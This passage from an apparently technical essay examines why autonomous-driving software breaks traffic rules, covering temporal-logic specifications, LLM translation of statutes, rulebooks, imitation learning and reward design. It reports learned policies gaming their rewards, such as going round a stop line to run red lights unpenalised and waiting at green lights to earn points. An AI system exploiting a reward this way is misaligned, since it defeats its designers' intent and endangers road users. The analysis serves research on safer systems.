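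A true-or-false check gives the same result for a car that creeps forward a few centimetres and one that drives off past the children. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that works on measured quantities, gives a number called robustness. This number is positive when the car meets the rule and negative when it breaks it, and its size shows by how much. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) cites earlier work that used signal temporal logic for lane keeping, speed limits and safe distances.

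For the condition "speed is at most v₀", robustness is v₀ minus the speed. Joining two conditions with "and" gives the smaller of their robustness values, and joining them with "or" gives the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. "Always" gives the smallest value over the whole period, and "eventually" gives the largest.

Suppose a car has stopped for a bus, v₀ is 0.1 metres per second, and the signal goes off at second 5. The speeds are invented.

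| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | on | on | on | on | on | off |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Margin (m/s) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.50 | −2.00 | not needed |

The second formula requires the car to stay stopped from second 0 to second 4, so its robustness is the smallest margin in that period, −2.00. The car set off about two seconds too early. A top speed of 0.30 during that period would have given −0.20, and a top speed of 0.04 would have given +0.06.

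The number measures only what the engineer chose to measure. A car that lurches forward at 3 metres per second and stops within a metre scores −2.9, which is worse than the score of a car that rolls past the whole bus at 2 metres per second. Measuring distance travelled past the stopping point would reverse that ranking, probably correctly. An engineer who combines speed and distance in one formula has to put them on a common scale, or the choice of units will determine which value is smaller.

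### Traffic codes that researchers have formalised

The 2020 motorway study tested its formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. These figures depend partly on the researchers' assumptions, such as a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and an allowance of 3 seconds for a driver to restore the gap after another car cut in. Every vehicle obeyed several other rules because none stopped, reversed or made a U-turn in the recordings, so those results confirm only that the formulas for these rules raised no false alarms.

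Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later did the same for junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Under their stop-sign formula, a car passing the stop line must already have stood still within a metre of it for at least 3 seconds. The sign only requires drivers to stop and give way, so the 3 seconds and the metre are engineering choices. About 90% of recorded vehicles complied, which the researchers considered low because most of the vehicles did not face a stop sign. The offenders mostly rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

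The two studies define "stopped" differently. The motorway paper sets the limit at 0.01 metres per second and the junction paper at 0.1. Under the stricter limit, the car in the invented trace already breaks the rule at second 2, when its speed is 0.04 metres per second, which may be only sensor noise. Tesla's rolling stops, which the software allowed at up to about 2.5 metres per second, would not count as stops under either limit.

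The junction rules also assume an unobstructed view and leave out police signals, pedestrians, cyclists and buses. Anyone using them for a city car would have to extend them to cover most of the situations that led to the recalls.

Part of the difficulty lies in the law. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, searched the Dutch traffic code for rules that would be hard to program. Most of the code was fairly concrete, because road users need clear rules to coordinate. But some rules that people apply easily are hard for a car to apply, such as the duty to give way to persons who "move with difficulty". The code also has a general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic, which ranks above the detailed regulations. It therefore creates an unwritten exception to all of them, which an engineer who encodes the regulations one at a time will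 miss.

A car that obeys one rule by a large margin can break another. Prakken recounts how police in California stopped a self-driving Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety, and the police applied a state law against driving slowly enough to impede traffic.

Prakken concludes that a car should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", since people sometimes accept a minor violation, such as passing a stationary vehicle where lane changes are forbidden and nothing is coming. That reasonably describes how people drive, but it is a poor justification for a manufacturer to design cars that break the rules, for the reasons given in the last section. Prakken accepts that even a rule-guided car needs a specification of what the law requires.

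### Translating statutes with language models

Writing these formulas by hand takes lawyers and logicians a long time, and someone has to repeat the work for every state and amendment. Several groups have tried to automate it with language models. According to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a system called TR2MTL used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators above. It reached 72.91% accuracy.

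In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules about solid white lines, drawn from German court decisions, into the logic programming language Prolog. Their prompt told the model to identify who must do what, describe the road scene including unstated facts, map the result to logic, and then write the code. The model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. With a prompt that had nineteen worked examples and no such steps, it got 12 right, and with the same kind of prompt and the rules in simplified English, it got 11. With so few rules, the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

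The model's kinds of mistakes are more useful to know than its score. It wrote "safe distance" into its code without specifying a distance. It tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, and it did not consistently rank conflicting rules. Code for the school bus law needs both an "until" condition and several thresholds.

A newer model would probably handle the "until" better, especially in a language with temporal operators, which Prolog lacks. But the thresholds are not in the statute, so choosing one is a policy decision, and someone should approve any threshold a model supplies.

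Software also has to find the rules that apply to a scene before translating them. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to match each one to the driving situations it covers. Without further training, the model found about 96% of the right situations, but only 19% of its matches were correct. It often linked a provision to crosswalks merely because the provision mentioned traffic lights. The researchers then trained a short set of extra inputs for each of 227 situation labels. Precision rose to 76% with almost no loss of coverage, and the combined score (F1) reached 0.804, against 0.513 for the best alternative they tried.

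They also report that the accuracy of the driving requirements derived from these provisions improved by 36.9% for things a car must do and 38.2% for things it must not do. But they measured accuracy by how closely the wording and meaning matched a reference text. A requirement can match the correct one almost word for word and still omit a "not" or an exception that changes what the car must do.

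At these error rates, a person has to check every translated rule. They can read the formula or run it on short invented drives with known answers, as Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did for situations that their recordings might not contain. For the Texas rule, the drives should include a bus that breaks down with its lights on and a road with only a turn lane down the middle.

### When two rules conflict

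Waymo's software was supposed to stay stopped for a school bus and also keep out of a bus's way. Each requirement can be written correctly as a formula, and a car may still be unable to satisfy both. The Dutch traffic code settles many such conflicts. An official's instructions override signs and rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and the lowest of several speed limits applies. Where the law has no such ranking, the designers have to provide one.

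A common approach is to assign each violation a penalty and choose the action with the lowest total. Suppose the penalty is 100 for passing the bus and 2 for each second of blocking it. The car predicts how long it will block the bus if it stays.

| Predicted blocking | Cost of staying | Cost of going | Weighted sum chooses | Priority order chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 | 100 | Stay | Stay |
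| 40 seconds | 80 | 100 | Stay | Stay |
| 60 seconds | 120 | 100 | Go | Stay |

A priority order compares the actions on the highest rule first and looks at a lower rule only to break a tie. Going violates the school bus rule and staying doesn't, so the car stays, whatever it predicts about blocking. A prediction error that turns 40 seconds into 60 sends the car past the bus under the weighted sum but doesn't change its decision under the priority order.

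Raising the penalty for passing the bus to 1,000 only moves the tipping point to 500 seconds. A large enough penalty gives the same choices as the priority order if the lower-priority penalty has a maximum. For example, if the software never counts more than 300 seconds of blocking, any penalty above 600 for passing the bus works. But someone has to know that maximum and recalculate the penalty for passing whenever a colleague adds another term to the sum.

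Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, built a general system on this idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. Designers may leave two rules unranked relative to each other if they don't care which takes priority, and may use a weighted sum only among rules of equal rank.

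The order in which rules are ranked affects the path a car takes. When nuTonomy's research car planned a path around a stationary vehicle, it crossed the lane boundary to leave more room if clearance ranked above lane keeping. If lane keeping ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

A rulebook ranks rules by priority but doesn't forbid any action outright, so it is weaker than a hard constraint. If every option breaks some rule, the car takes the least bad one. With harm to people ranked above the school bus rule, a car could still move off if staying put would cause a crash. That seems right, but a false prediction of a crash could then make the car move off, just as a false prediction of blocking once did. The ranking can also be wrong, as it may have been for the Waymos that entered Bay Area construction zones to avoid other hazards.

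Priority orders have a practical weakness too. If sensor noise gives two equally legal paths violation scores of 0.02 and 0.03 on the top rule, the car will choose the path with the lower score and ignore everything ranked below that rule, including comfort and progress. Engineers can avoid this by counting very small violations as zero, but they then have to choose another threshold.

The method has not been applied to a whole traffic code. Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules, and estimated that fully covering the traffic code of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They thought that regulators rather than engineers should set the most important rankings, after public debate.

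### A correct formula with a wrong fact

Manas (2023) notes that engineers still have to map a formalised rule to sensor data. If that mapping fails, the formula can indicate compliance during an obvious violation. Both school bus formulas have the form "if duty, then …", which is true whenever the "if" part is false. If the car never detects the flashing lights, the "if" part evaluates to false, and the software classifies driving past the bus as compliant.

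This probably would have happened on East Oltorf Street, where the remote agent gave the car a wrong answer about the bus's signals. If the software stored that answer as a fact, the formula would have treated the duty as over, even though a remote agent's opinion is not one of the events that end it. A better design would treat the answer as evidence about the lights and weigh it against what the car's own cameras show.

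Engineers can make some of these errors harmless by giving the signal three possible values: active, inactive and unknown. If the car may proceed only when the value is "inactive", a passing truck that hides the lights delays it by a few seconds. The extra value doesn't help when the software reports the wrong state with high confidence. To catch those errors, whoever checks the car has to get the state of the lights from another source, such as the cameras on the bus.

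## How copying human drivers produces violations

Checking a recorded drive against a formula shows whether a car broke a rule, but not why. If the car's driving policy learned by imitation, the search for a cause starts with the quantity its training maximised.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe that quantity for a family of research models at Waymo. They divide each road user's motion into small steps from a fixed list, much as a language model divides text into words. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to maximise

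Σ log p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the road user did next, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to that action. The sum contains no term for legality. If a recorded driver ran a red light, training makes running it more probable in similar situations.

A policy trained to copy human drivers can break a rule for at least four reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others.

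### The recorded drivers broke the rule

Suppose that a fraction q of recorded drivers pass a stopped school bus, in situations that look the same to the policy. If the policy gives passing a probability p, its average score in those situations is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q. A perfectly trained model therefore assigns passing the same probability it had among the recorded drivers.

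Nobody knows q precisely for school buses. The main American figures come from a one-day count organised by NASDPTS, an association of state school transport directors. School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026) reports that 101,334 bus drivers counted 56,024 illegal passes. That is 0.55 per bus per day, the lowest figure since the survey began in 2011. Scaled up, the count implies about 38.4 million passes a year. The rate varies by place, and OSPI's *School Buses Are Back* (2026) reports 960 passes counted by 3,419 drivers in Washington state, or 0.28 per bus.

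The bus drivers did not count the cars that stopped, so we can't calculate a rate per encounter from these figures. School Transportation News reports that Michael Hout, a visual attention expert at New Mexico State University, has called for data on legal stops as well. If a bus meets 50 cars a day that are required to stop (an invented number), 0.55 passes a day would make q 1.1%.

In *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings of Chinese junctions, 18.06% of motor vehicles ran the red light at the worst site, in Chongqing. There is less evidence on stop signs, but rolling stops were common among the offenders in the junction recordings that Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff tested. Drivers in Waymo's public dataset often exceeded the speed limit and followed too closely, according to *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022).

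It matters whose driving the engineers record. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, who presumably break fewer rules than the public. But their model learns to predict eight road users in each scene, all with the same objective, so it learns from ordinary drivers too.

A policy can learn the human violation rate without reproducing it. Suppose 5% of drivers pass the bus, regardless of the circumstances. A policy that samples from what it learned will pass the bus in about 50 of 1,000 encounters. A policy that always takes the most likely action will never pass it, because waiting is 95% likely.

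But people don't break rules at random. Suppose instead that most violations happen when other cars are already driving past.

| Situation | Encounters | Share of people who pass | Passes if the policy samples | Passes if it takes the most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other car is passing | 950 | 2% | 19 | 0 |
| Other cars are passing | 50 | 62% | 31 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 50 |

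In this case, always taking the most likely action gives the same overall violation rate as sampling, but all the violations occur in one kind of situation, where the car breaks the rule every time.

Some policies output a speed or a path directly instead of assigning probabilities to a list of actions. If training minimises squared error, the best output is the average of what people did. If 95% of drivers are stationary and 5% are moving at 6 metres per second, that average is 0.3 metres per second. The car would creep forward at every bus, although hardly any human drivers did.

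*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports an experiment with rules from the British Highway Code. A policy trained by imitation reliably kept to safe speeds in ordinary conditions but complied only 43.6% of the time on icy roads. The researchers attribute this to the policy matching its demonstrations, which did not always follow the rules.

### Rare situations barely change the average

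Most driving is uneventful. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 8,000 hours of driving collected by the chip-maker NVIDIA and found that 91.8% of it was lane keeping.

Suppose the policy gives staying put for a stopped school bus a probability of 0.5 when it should give 0.99. Correcting this raises the score on each school-bus example by log(0.99/0.5), or about 0.68. If one training example in 100,000 shows a stopped school bus, as assumed earlier, the overall average rises by 0.0000068. Raising the score on every lane-keeping example by 0.001 raises the average by 0.00092, more than 130 times as much.

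A large enough network could learn to stop for buses while also getting better at keeping its lane. But engineers who watch only the average error would see almost no sign that the network still passes buses, and might stop training before it learns to stop for them.

Rarity also limits the variety of the training data. Baniodeh and colleagues made 541 million training examples from 59.8 million half-minute recordings, about nine from each. If one in 100,000 examples showed a stopped school bus, there would be about 5,400 of them, but they might come from only 600 recordings. Few of those recordings would show the bus from a side street, the view the Waymo in Atlanta had.

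*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues at the chip-maker Qualcomm, 2026) gave rare braking and acceleration up to 15 times the normal weight in training, because hard braking made up about 1.5% of the recorded frames and starting from rest about 2.8%. It also trained the network to report the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. With both changes, the planned path crossed the stop line in 6.8% of red-light cases, down from 7.3%, but false stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

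The reporting task alone also lowered the figure to 6.8%, so the extra weight apparently brought no further improvement at red lights, although it made the car's speed at the stop line more accurate. The researchers gave no margins of error and did not measure rule compliance with the weighting alone.

Rarity better explains violations involving school buses than those involving red lights. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a traffic light or road sign in more than 55% of the scenes in the research datasets they examined.

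### The policy learns the wrong cue

Imitation learning rewards a policy for using any cue that predicts what the driver did, even one that had no influence on the driver. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road it fails to brake, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. The policy drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information.

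A car's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way. A policy that makes ten predictions a second and always predicts no change will be right 599 times out of 600 during a one-minute wait at a red light. Naumann and colleagues left motion history out of their model for this reason. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale hid the history in half of the training examples for the early imitation policy they built at Waymo (*ChauffeurNet*, 2018).

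A policy may also learn to follow neighbouring cars. At a traffic light, the cars in the next lane usually set off because the light has turned green, so a policy that moves when they do will usually match the human driver. At a stopped school bus, the same policy would pass illegally as soon as another driver did. On East Oltorf Street, other drivers had passed the bus before the Waymo did, but the remote assistant's wrong answer is enough to explain that violation.

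A policy that doesn't receive the right cue as input can only learn a substitute. Baniodeh and colleagues list position, heading, velocity and size as inputs for each road user, and traffic lights as a separate input, but they don't mention a school bus's stop arm or flashing lights. A model with only those inputs would have to infer from the surrounding traffic that a bus was picking up children. The system Waymo described in December 2025 also uses camera images directly, so its cars may not have this gap. Public datasets have a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues found that few of them label traffic lights and signs in a structured way.

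An engineer can test whether a car has learned the wrong cue by deleting the right one and seeing whether the car behaves differently. When the ChauffeurNet team deleted stop signs in simulation, the car no longer stopped. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger version of this test on a network that had learned from rule-obeying demonstrations. It replayed 580 simulated scenes with the signs turned into anonymous objects, and compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, so the network was clearly using the signs.

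Finding the right information inside a network is weaker evidence that the network uses it to plan. The Qualcomm network's report of the light's colour matched the perception system's 93.7% of the time, but Sudhakar and colleagues caution that this does not show the planned path depended on that information.

A policy can also learn the wrong cue without copying anyone. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a policy that learned by driving among copies of itself. The researchers watched recordings of 117 of its stop-sign violations and found that it stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching the junction. Many people drive this way too, and Tesla's programmed rolling stop had similar conditions, so a rolling stop alone doesn't show that a policy learned the behavior from people.

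### Small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

The policy trains only on situations that human drivers reached, but on the road it has to act from wherever its own earlier actions have put it.

Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and after its first mistake keeps making them for the rest of a T-step drive. A first mistake at step t then leads to about T − t more. Summed over the drive, this gives roughly εT²/2 mistakes on average, compared with the εT expected from the training error. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 mistakes instead of 0.1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the number of extra mistakes from imitation can grow with the square of T in this way. This is the worst case, and a policy that knows how to recover does much better.

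Even a small chance of error at each decision adds up over a long wait. A car that waits 30 seconds for a school bus and makes ten decisions a second has to choose to stay 300 times. If it samples its actions and gives moving off a probability of 0.001 each time, it will leave early in about 26% of such waits. Once it is halfway past the bus, it is in a position few recorded drivers were in, so the training data has few examples of what to do next.

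In early experiments at Waymo, the ChauffeurNet team found that imitating 30 million examples did not make a policy robust enough for complex driving. They then shifted some of the recorded paths so that the policy had to learn to steer back, and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation alone did well in easy situations, but adding reward training cut failures by over 38% in the hardest ones. Those failures were collisions and departures from the road, so the result is only indirect evidence about traffic rules.

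Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, isolated the effect of unfamiliar positions. They generated artificial camera images of recorded scenes, including views from up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path. A planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial ones from the same positions. It scored 44.2 on artificial images from the shifted positions, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar positions rather than the artificial images.

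They affected some rules more than others. On the public leaderboard, the same planner's score for keeping out of oncoming lanes fell from 99.1 to 84.2, while its traffic-light score fell only from 99.5 to 98.0. Drifting into unfamiliar positions may therefore explain wrong-side driving better than red-light running, although the traffic-light score has problems.

### What benchmarks count as a violation

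Cao and colleagues' benchmark, NAVSIM v2, multiplies a policy's score for a scene by zero if it runs a red light, unless the recorded human driver broke the same rule in that scene. *CodeWAM* (2026), which uses a corrected version of the scoring software, gives the formula for this exception, in which a policy's score m on a rule becomes 1 whenever the human's score is 0.

This filter prevents unfair penalties for labelling errors, or for briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle, but it also hides violations that the policy copied from human drivers. Suppose human drivers ran the light in 50 of 1,000 scenes and a policy runs it in the same 50. Its true compliance is 95%, but the benchmark gives it 100%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving is "not always a gold standard for safety". *DriveFuture* (2026) notes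 that some published scores also predate a fix to the filter, so totals from different papers may not be comparable.

A score of 99 on NAVSIM v2's traffic-light metric is almost no evidence that a planner responds to traffic lights. A baseline that ignores the cameras and continues at its current speed gets 99.3 on the original scenes, and the best planners get 100. Each plan covers only four seconds, and under that baseline a car already waiting at a red light stays there.

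Qualcomm's red-light measure has the same gap as the filter, because it counts a crossing only when the human stayed behind the line. An older benchmark, nuPlan, does not score traffic-light compliance. *DriveZero* (2026), a paper from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes adding a red-light term to the training of a reward-trained policy. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, again counting only scenes where the human complied. However, the policy's scores fell in all six nuPlan tests, so an engineer who looked only at nuPlan would have rejected the change.

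Waymo runs a public challenge that scores simulated road users by how closely their behaviour matches recorded traffic, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026). *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the challenge added a measure of red-light running in 2025, with a weight of only 0.05. Realistic traffic should include some drivers who run red lights, so copying human violations can be correct in this challenge, and a high score is no evidence that a policy is fit to drive a car.

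Tests in the CARLA simulator avoid the problem because they don't compare the system with a recorded human, and they can count each kind of violation separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) shows why separate counts are useful. One system, Transfuser, committed at most 0.21 red-light violations per kilometre on any of four sets of routes, but on one set it committed 1.54 stop-sign violations per kilometre, the highest rate of the four systems. Another, LMDrive, committed no stop-sign violations on that set but 2.89 red-light violations per kilometre on a different one. Most of the red-light violations happened when the light had been red for a while, so they were not caused by cars entering late on yellow.

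### Would more data and larger models be enough?

Supporters of scaling expect these failures to shrink as the data and models grow, and good evidence shows that driving improves overall. Baniodeh and colleagues found that with more computing power, their models' training error fell predictably and their performance in closed-loop simulation improved. They also found that, for the same computing power, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest that driving models may need more data to learn the less common kinds of driving. Naumann and colleagues trained on datasets from 16 to 8,192 hours, and *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises their gains as roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data produced roughly the same improvement.

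More data should make rare situations less of a problem, and it may cover more of the positions that the car drifts into. It can also expose a wrong cue, such as moving because neighbouring cars moved, if the new recordings include enough cases where those cars moved and the driver rightly stayed put. But more recordings of the same kinds of driver can't correct a violation that those drivers commit, because they only bring the policy's violation rate closer to the drivers' rate. A larger model may also get better at recognising when people break the rule.

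The Qualcomm study is unusual in plotting a traffic violation against the amount of training data. Red-light crossings fell as the training set grew, and the modified policy matched the full-data baseline with about 70% of the data. But with all of the data, it still planned to cross the line in 6.8% of cases. If each quadrupling of the data halved this rate, reducing it to 0.068% would take 10,000 times as much data. The actual rate could fall faster or slower, and the choice of data also matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

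TrafficSignBench gives the most direct evidence on categorical rules. Smirnova and colleagues tested planners in 5,800 simulated scenes and counted a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. The imitation planner PlanT-2 succeeded in 5.9% of scenes, compared with about 3% for two reward-trained planners and 7% to 9% for hand-written ones. None of these planners had explicit access to the sign rules, so their failures can't all be due to copying people.

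The researchers then gave PlanT-2 the signs as input and trained it on about 29,000 demonstrations from programs that obeyed them. Its success rate rose to 72.3%, and it obeyed the sign in 96.6% of scenes. Most of its remaining failures were collisions, wrong turns and other trouble reaching the destination.

Imitation can therefore teach a categorical rule from a fairly small dataset, at least in a simulator that identifies every sign correctly. But the demonstrators obeyed the rule, the network's input showed what triggered it, and every rule came up often in training. A policy that learns about school buses from ordinary recordings may have none of these advantages.

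Even the improved planner broke the rule in 3.4% of scenes, and at crosswalks and roundabouts it complied only about 81% of the time. A fleet that met 2,000 stopped school buses a week and passed 3.4% of them would commit 68 violations. None of these benchmarks measures stopping for a school bus, so any prediction of how scaling would affect that rule must be extrapolated from results on signs and signals, which are far more common in the data.

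## How reward training puts a price on violations

A policy trained only on rewards has no human drivers to copy, so it can't pick up their habits. It breaks rules for a different reason: a violation sometimes scores better than compliance. Designers typically write the reward for each time step t in a form like

r_t = a·progress_t + b·comfort_t − Σ C_k·v_k,t

where a and b are weights, v_k,t is 1 if the car breaks rule k at that step and 0 if it doesn't, and C_k is the penalty. Training maximises the expected total. The formula treats a violation as an expense, measured in the same points as progress and comfort, so a well-trained policy will break rule k whenever doing so gains more than C_k points.

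### When it pays to pass the bus

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward function deducts one point per second of waiting and 50 points for passing a school bus with active signals, and that a bus stop lasts 30 seconds. The car's perception system estimates a probability p that the signals are active. Waiting loses 30 points whether they are or not. Passing loses 50 points if they are active and nothing otherwise, which averages 50p. Passing therefore loses fewer points on average whenever 50p < 30, or p < 0.6. At p = 0.55, the car passes the bus even though, by its own estimate, the signals are more likely than not to be active.

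More generally, if waiting reduces the reward by B and the penalty is C, the car passes whenever p, the probability that the signals are active, is below B/C. If the expected wait is longer than 50 seconds, B/C is above 1, so the car passes even when p is 1.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers the threshold to 0.03, but the car then also waits for many buses whose signals are off.

| Probability that the signals are active | Cost of waiting | Cost of passing, penalty 50 | Cost of passing, penalty 1,000 |
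|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.5 (passes) | 10 (passes) |
| 0.05 | 30 | 2.5 (passes) | 50 (waits) |
| 0.50 | 30 | 25 (passes) | 500 (waits) |
| 0.90 | 30 | 45 (waits) | 900 (waits) |

In the second row, 19 of every 20 buses are inactive, and with the higher penalty the car stops for all of them.

The penalty controls both how much the car will gain by knowingly breaking the rule and how cautious it is when unsure. A priority order would settle the first question, but engineers would still have to choose the probability p at which the car treats a bus as active. Better perception makes that choice easier. If p is nearly always below 0.01 or above 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 causes few needless stops.

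### Why a high penalty may not be enough

Discounting shrinks penalties that arrive late. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner in simulation with ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99. With those settings, a crash 10 seconds after the decision that caused it counts for 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its full penalty, while the time saved by the same decision counts almost in full.

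Discounting also makes waiting more expensive, because it postpones every reward that lies ahead. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, a study from Apple, used a factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds. Suppose that the rewards ahead are worth 4 points once the car gets moving, and that running a red light costs 0.5. Ignoring the risk of a crash, running the light pays if the car would otherwise wait n steps and

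4·(1 − 0.999^n) > 0.5

This holds from n = 134, or about 40 seconds. The Apple researchers capped red lights in training at 10 seconds so that drivers with a substantial red-light penalty would never gain by going early. They report that the trained policy also waits at the much longer red lights in some benchmarks. It may do so only because it never learned how much reward it loses by waiting at a long red light. If so, further training with realistic lights could undo this behaviour.

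A penalty also has no effect if the situation it covers never comes up in training. Apple's team partly addressed this by discarding about 80% of the simulated experience, mostly ordinary driving whose outcome the system had already predicted well. Training then concentrated on the events it had predicted badly. This helps with events that are rare in the simulator but not with events that are missing from it. Neither Apple's reward nor CaRL's has a term for school buses, so neither gives a policy any reason to stop for one except to avoid a collision.

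Even when the situation comes up, the penalty may differ slightly from the rule. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a University of Tartu attempt to reproduce Apple's approach. The researchers penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go round the end of the line and run the light without a penalty. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected.

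The same policy received no penalty for ignoring a stop line, because the map did not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, the side-road car went first 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to serve the line's purpose by avoiding the other car, but it had not learned which car had to give way.

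Rewarding good behaviour can also produce bad driving. Jaeger and colleagues retrained an older planner, Roach, whose reward gave points for driving at the right speed, including standing still at a red light. Some of the resulting policies waited at green lights until they turned red, because standing still at a red light earned points at no risk. Most eventually stopped waiting but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

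### Published rewards that favoured a crash

Designers can catch some of these mistakes by examining the reward before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 research papers and developed eight checks for a driving reward. They studied ten of the papers in detail. This mostly meant writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

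One way to check a reward function is to compare its score for a car that stays parked with its score for a car that sets off and crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would choose the parked car, but of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could calculate both scores, seven gave the crash the higher score.

Another check asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let G be the total reward for a drive and p now be the chance of arriving safely. The two choices are equally good when

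G(parked) = p·G(arrives) + (1 − p)·G(crashes)

Suppose staying parked scores 0, a completed 10 km trip scores 100, and a crash halfway scores 50 for progress minus a penalty of 200. Driving then breaks even with staying parked when the car completes 60% of its trips. At that rate, it completes three trips for every two crashes, which makes 40 km of driving, or one crash every 20 km. Although the penalty is twice the value of a full trip, a car that crashes every 20 km scores as well as a parked one. To raise the break-even distance to a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be 10 million points.

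Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that, even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

Researchers choose low penalties because a beginner policy crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is very high, it correctly learns not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But they found that all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward covered ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as results.

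The review covered academic rewards from 2021 or earlier and concentrated on crashes, so it doesn't show how heavily Waymo or Tesla penalizes a traffic violation. But newer rewards can fail the same checks. CaRL's reward gives up to 100 points for completing the route, and a collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. A car that crashes halfway therefore scores about 49, while one that stays parked scores 0. This scoring is tolerable for comparing planners in a simulator but would be a bad basis for deciding whether a car should go out in fog.

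An engineer can check a traffic rule the same way, by scoring two drives that differ only in whether the car breaks the rule.

### Training to a budget

Instead of guessing the right penalty, designers can state how many violations they will accept and let the training find the penalty. This is constrained training. In the form given by *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023), a study of robot hands, each unwanted event has a cost c_t, and the task is to

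maximise E[Σ γ^t·r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t·c_t] ≤ d

where E is the average over many drives and d is the budget. If c_t is 1 for each violation and we ignore discounting, the second sum is the expected number of violations.

A common way to solve this uses a multiplier λ, which acts as the penalty. The policy trains on r_t − λ·c_t for a while, the software measures the violation rate V, and then it updates the multiplier:

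λ ← max(0, λ + η·(V − d))

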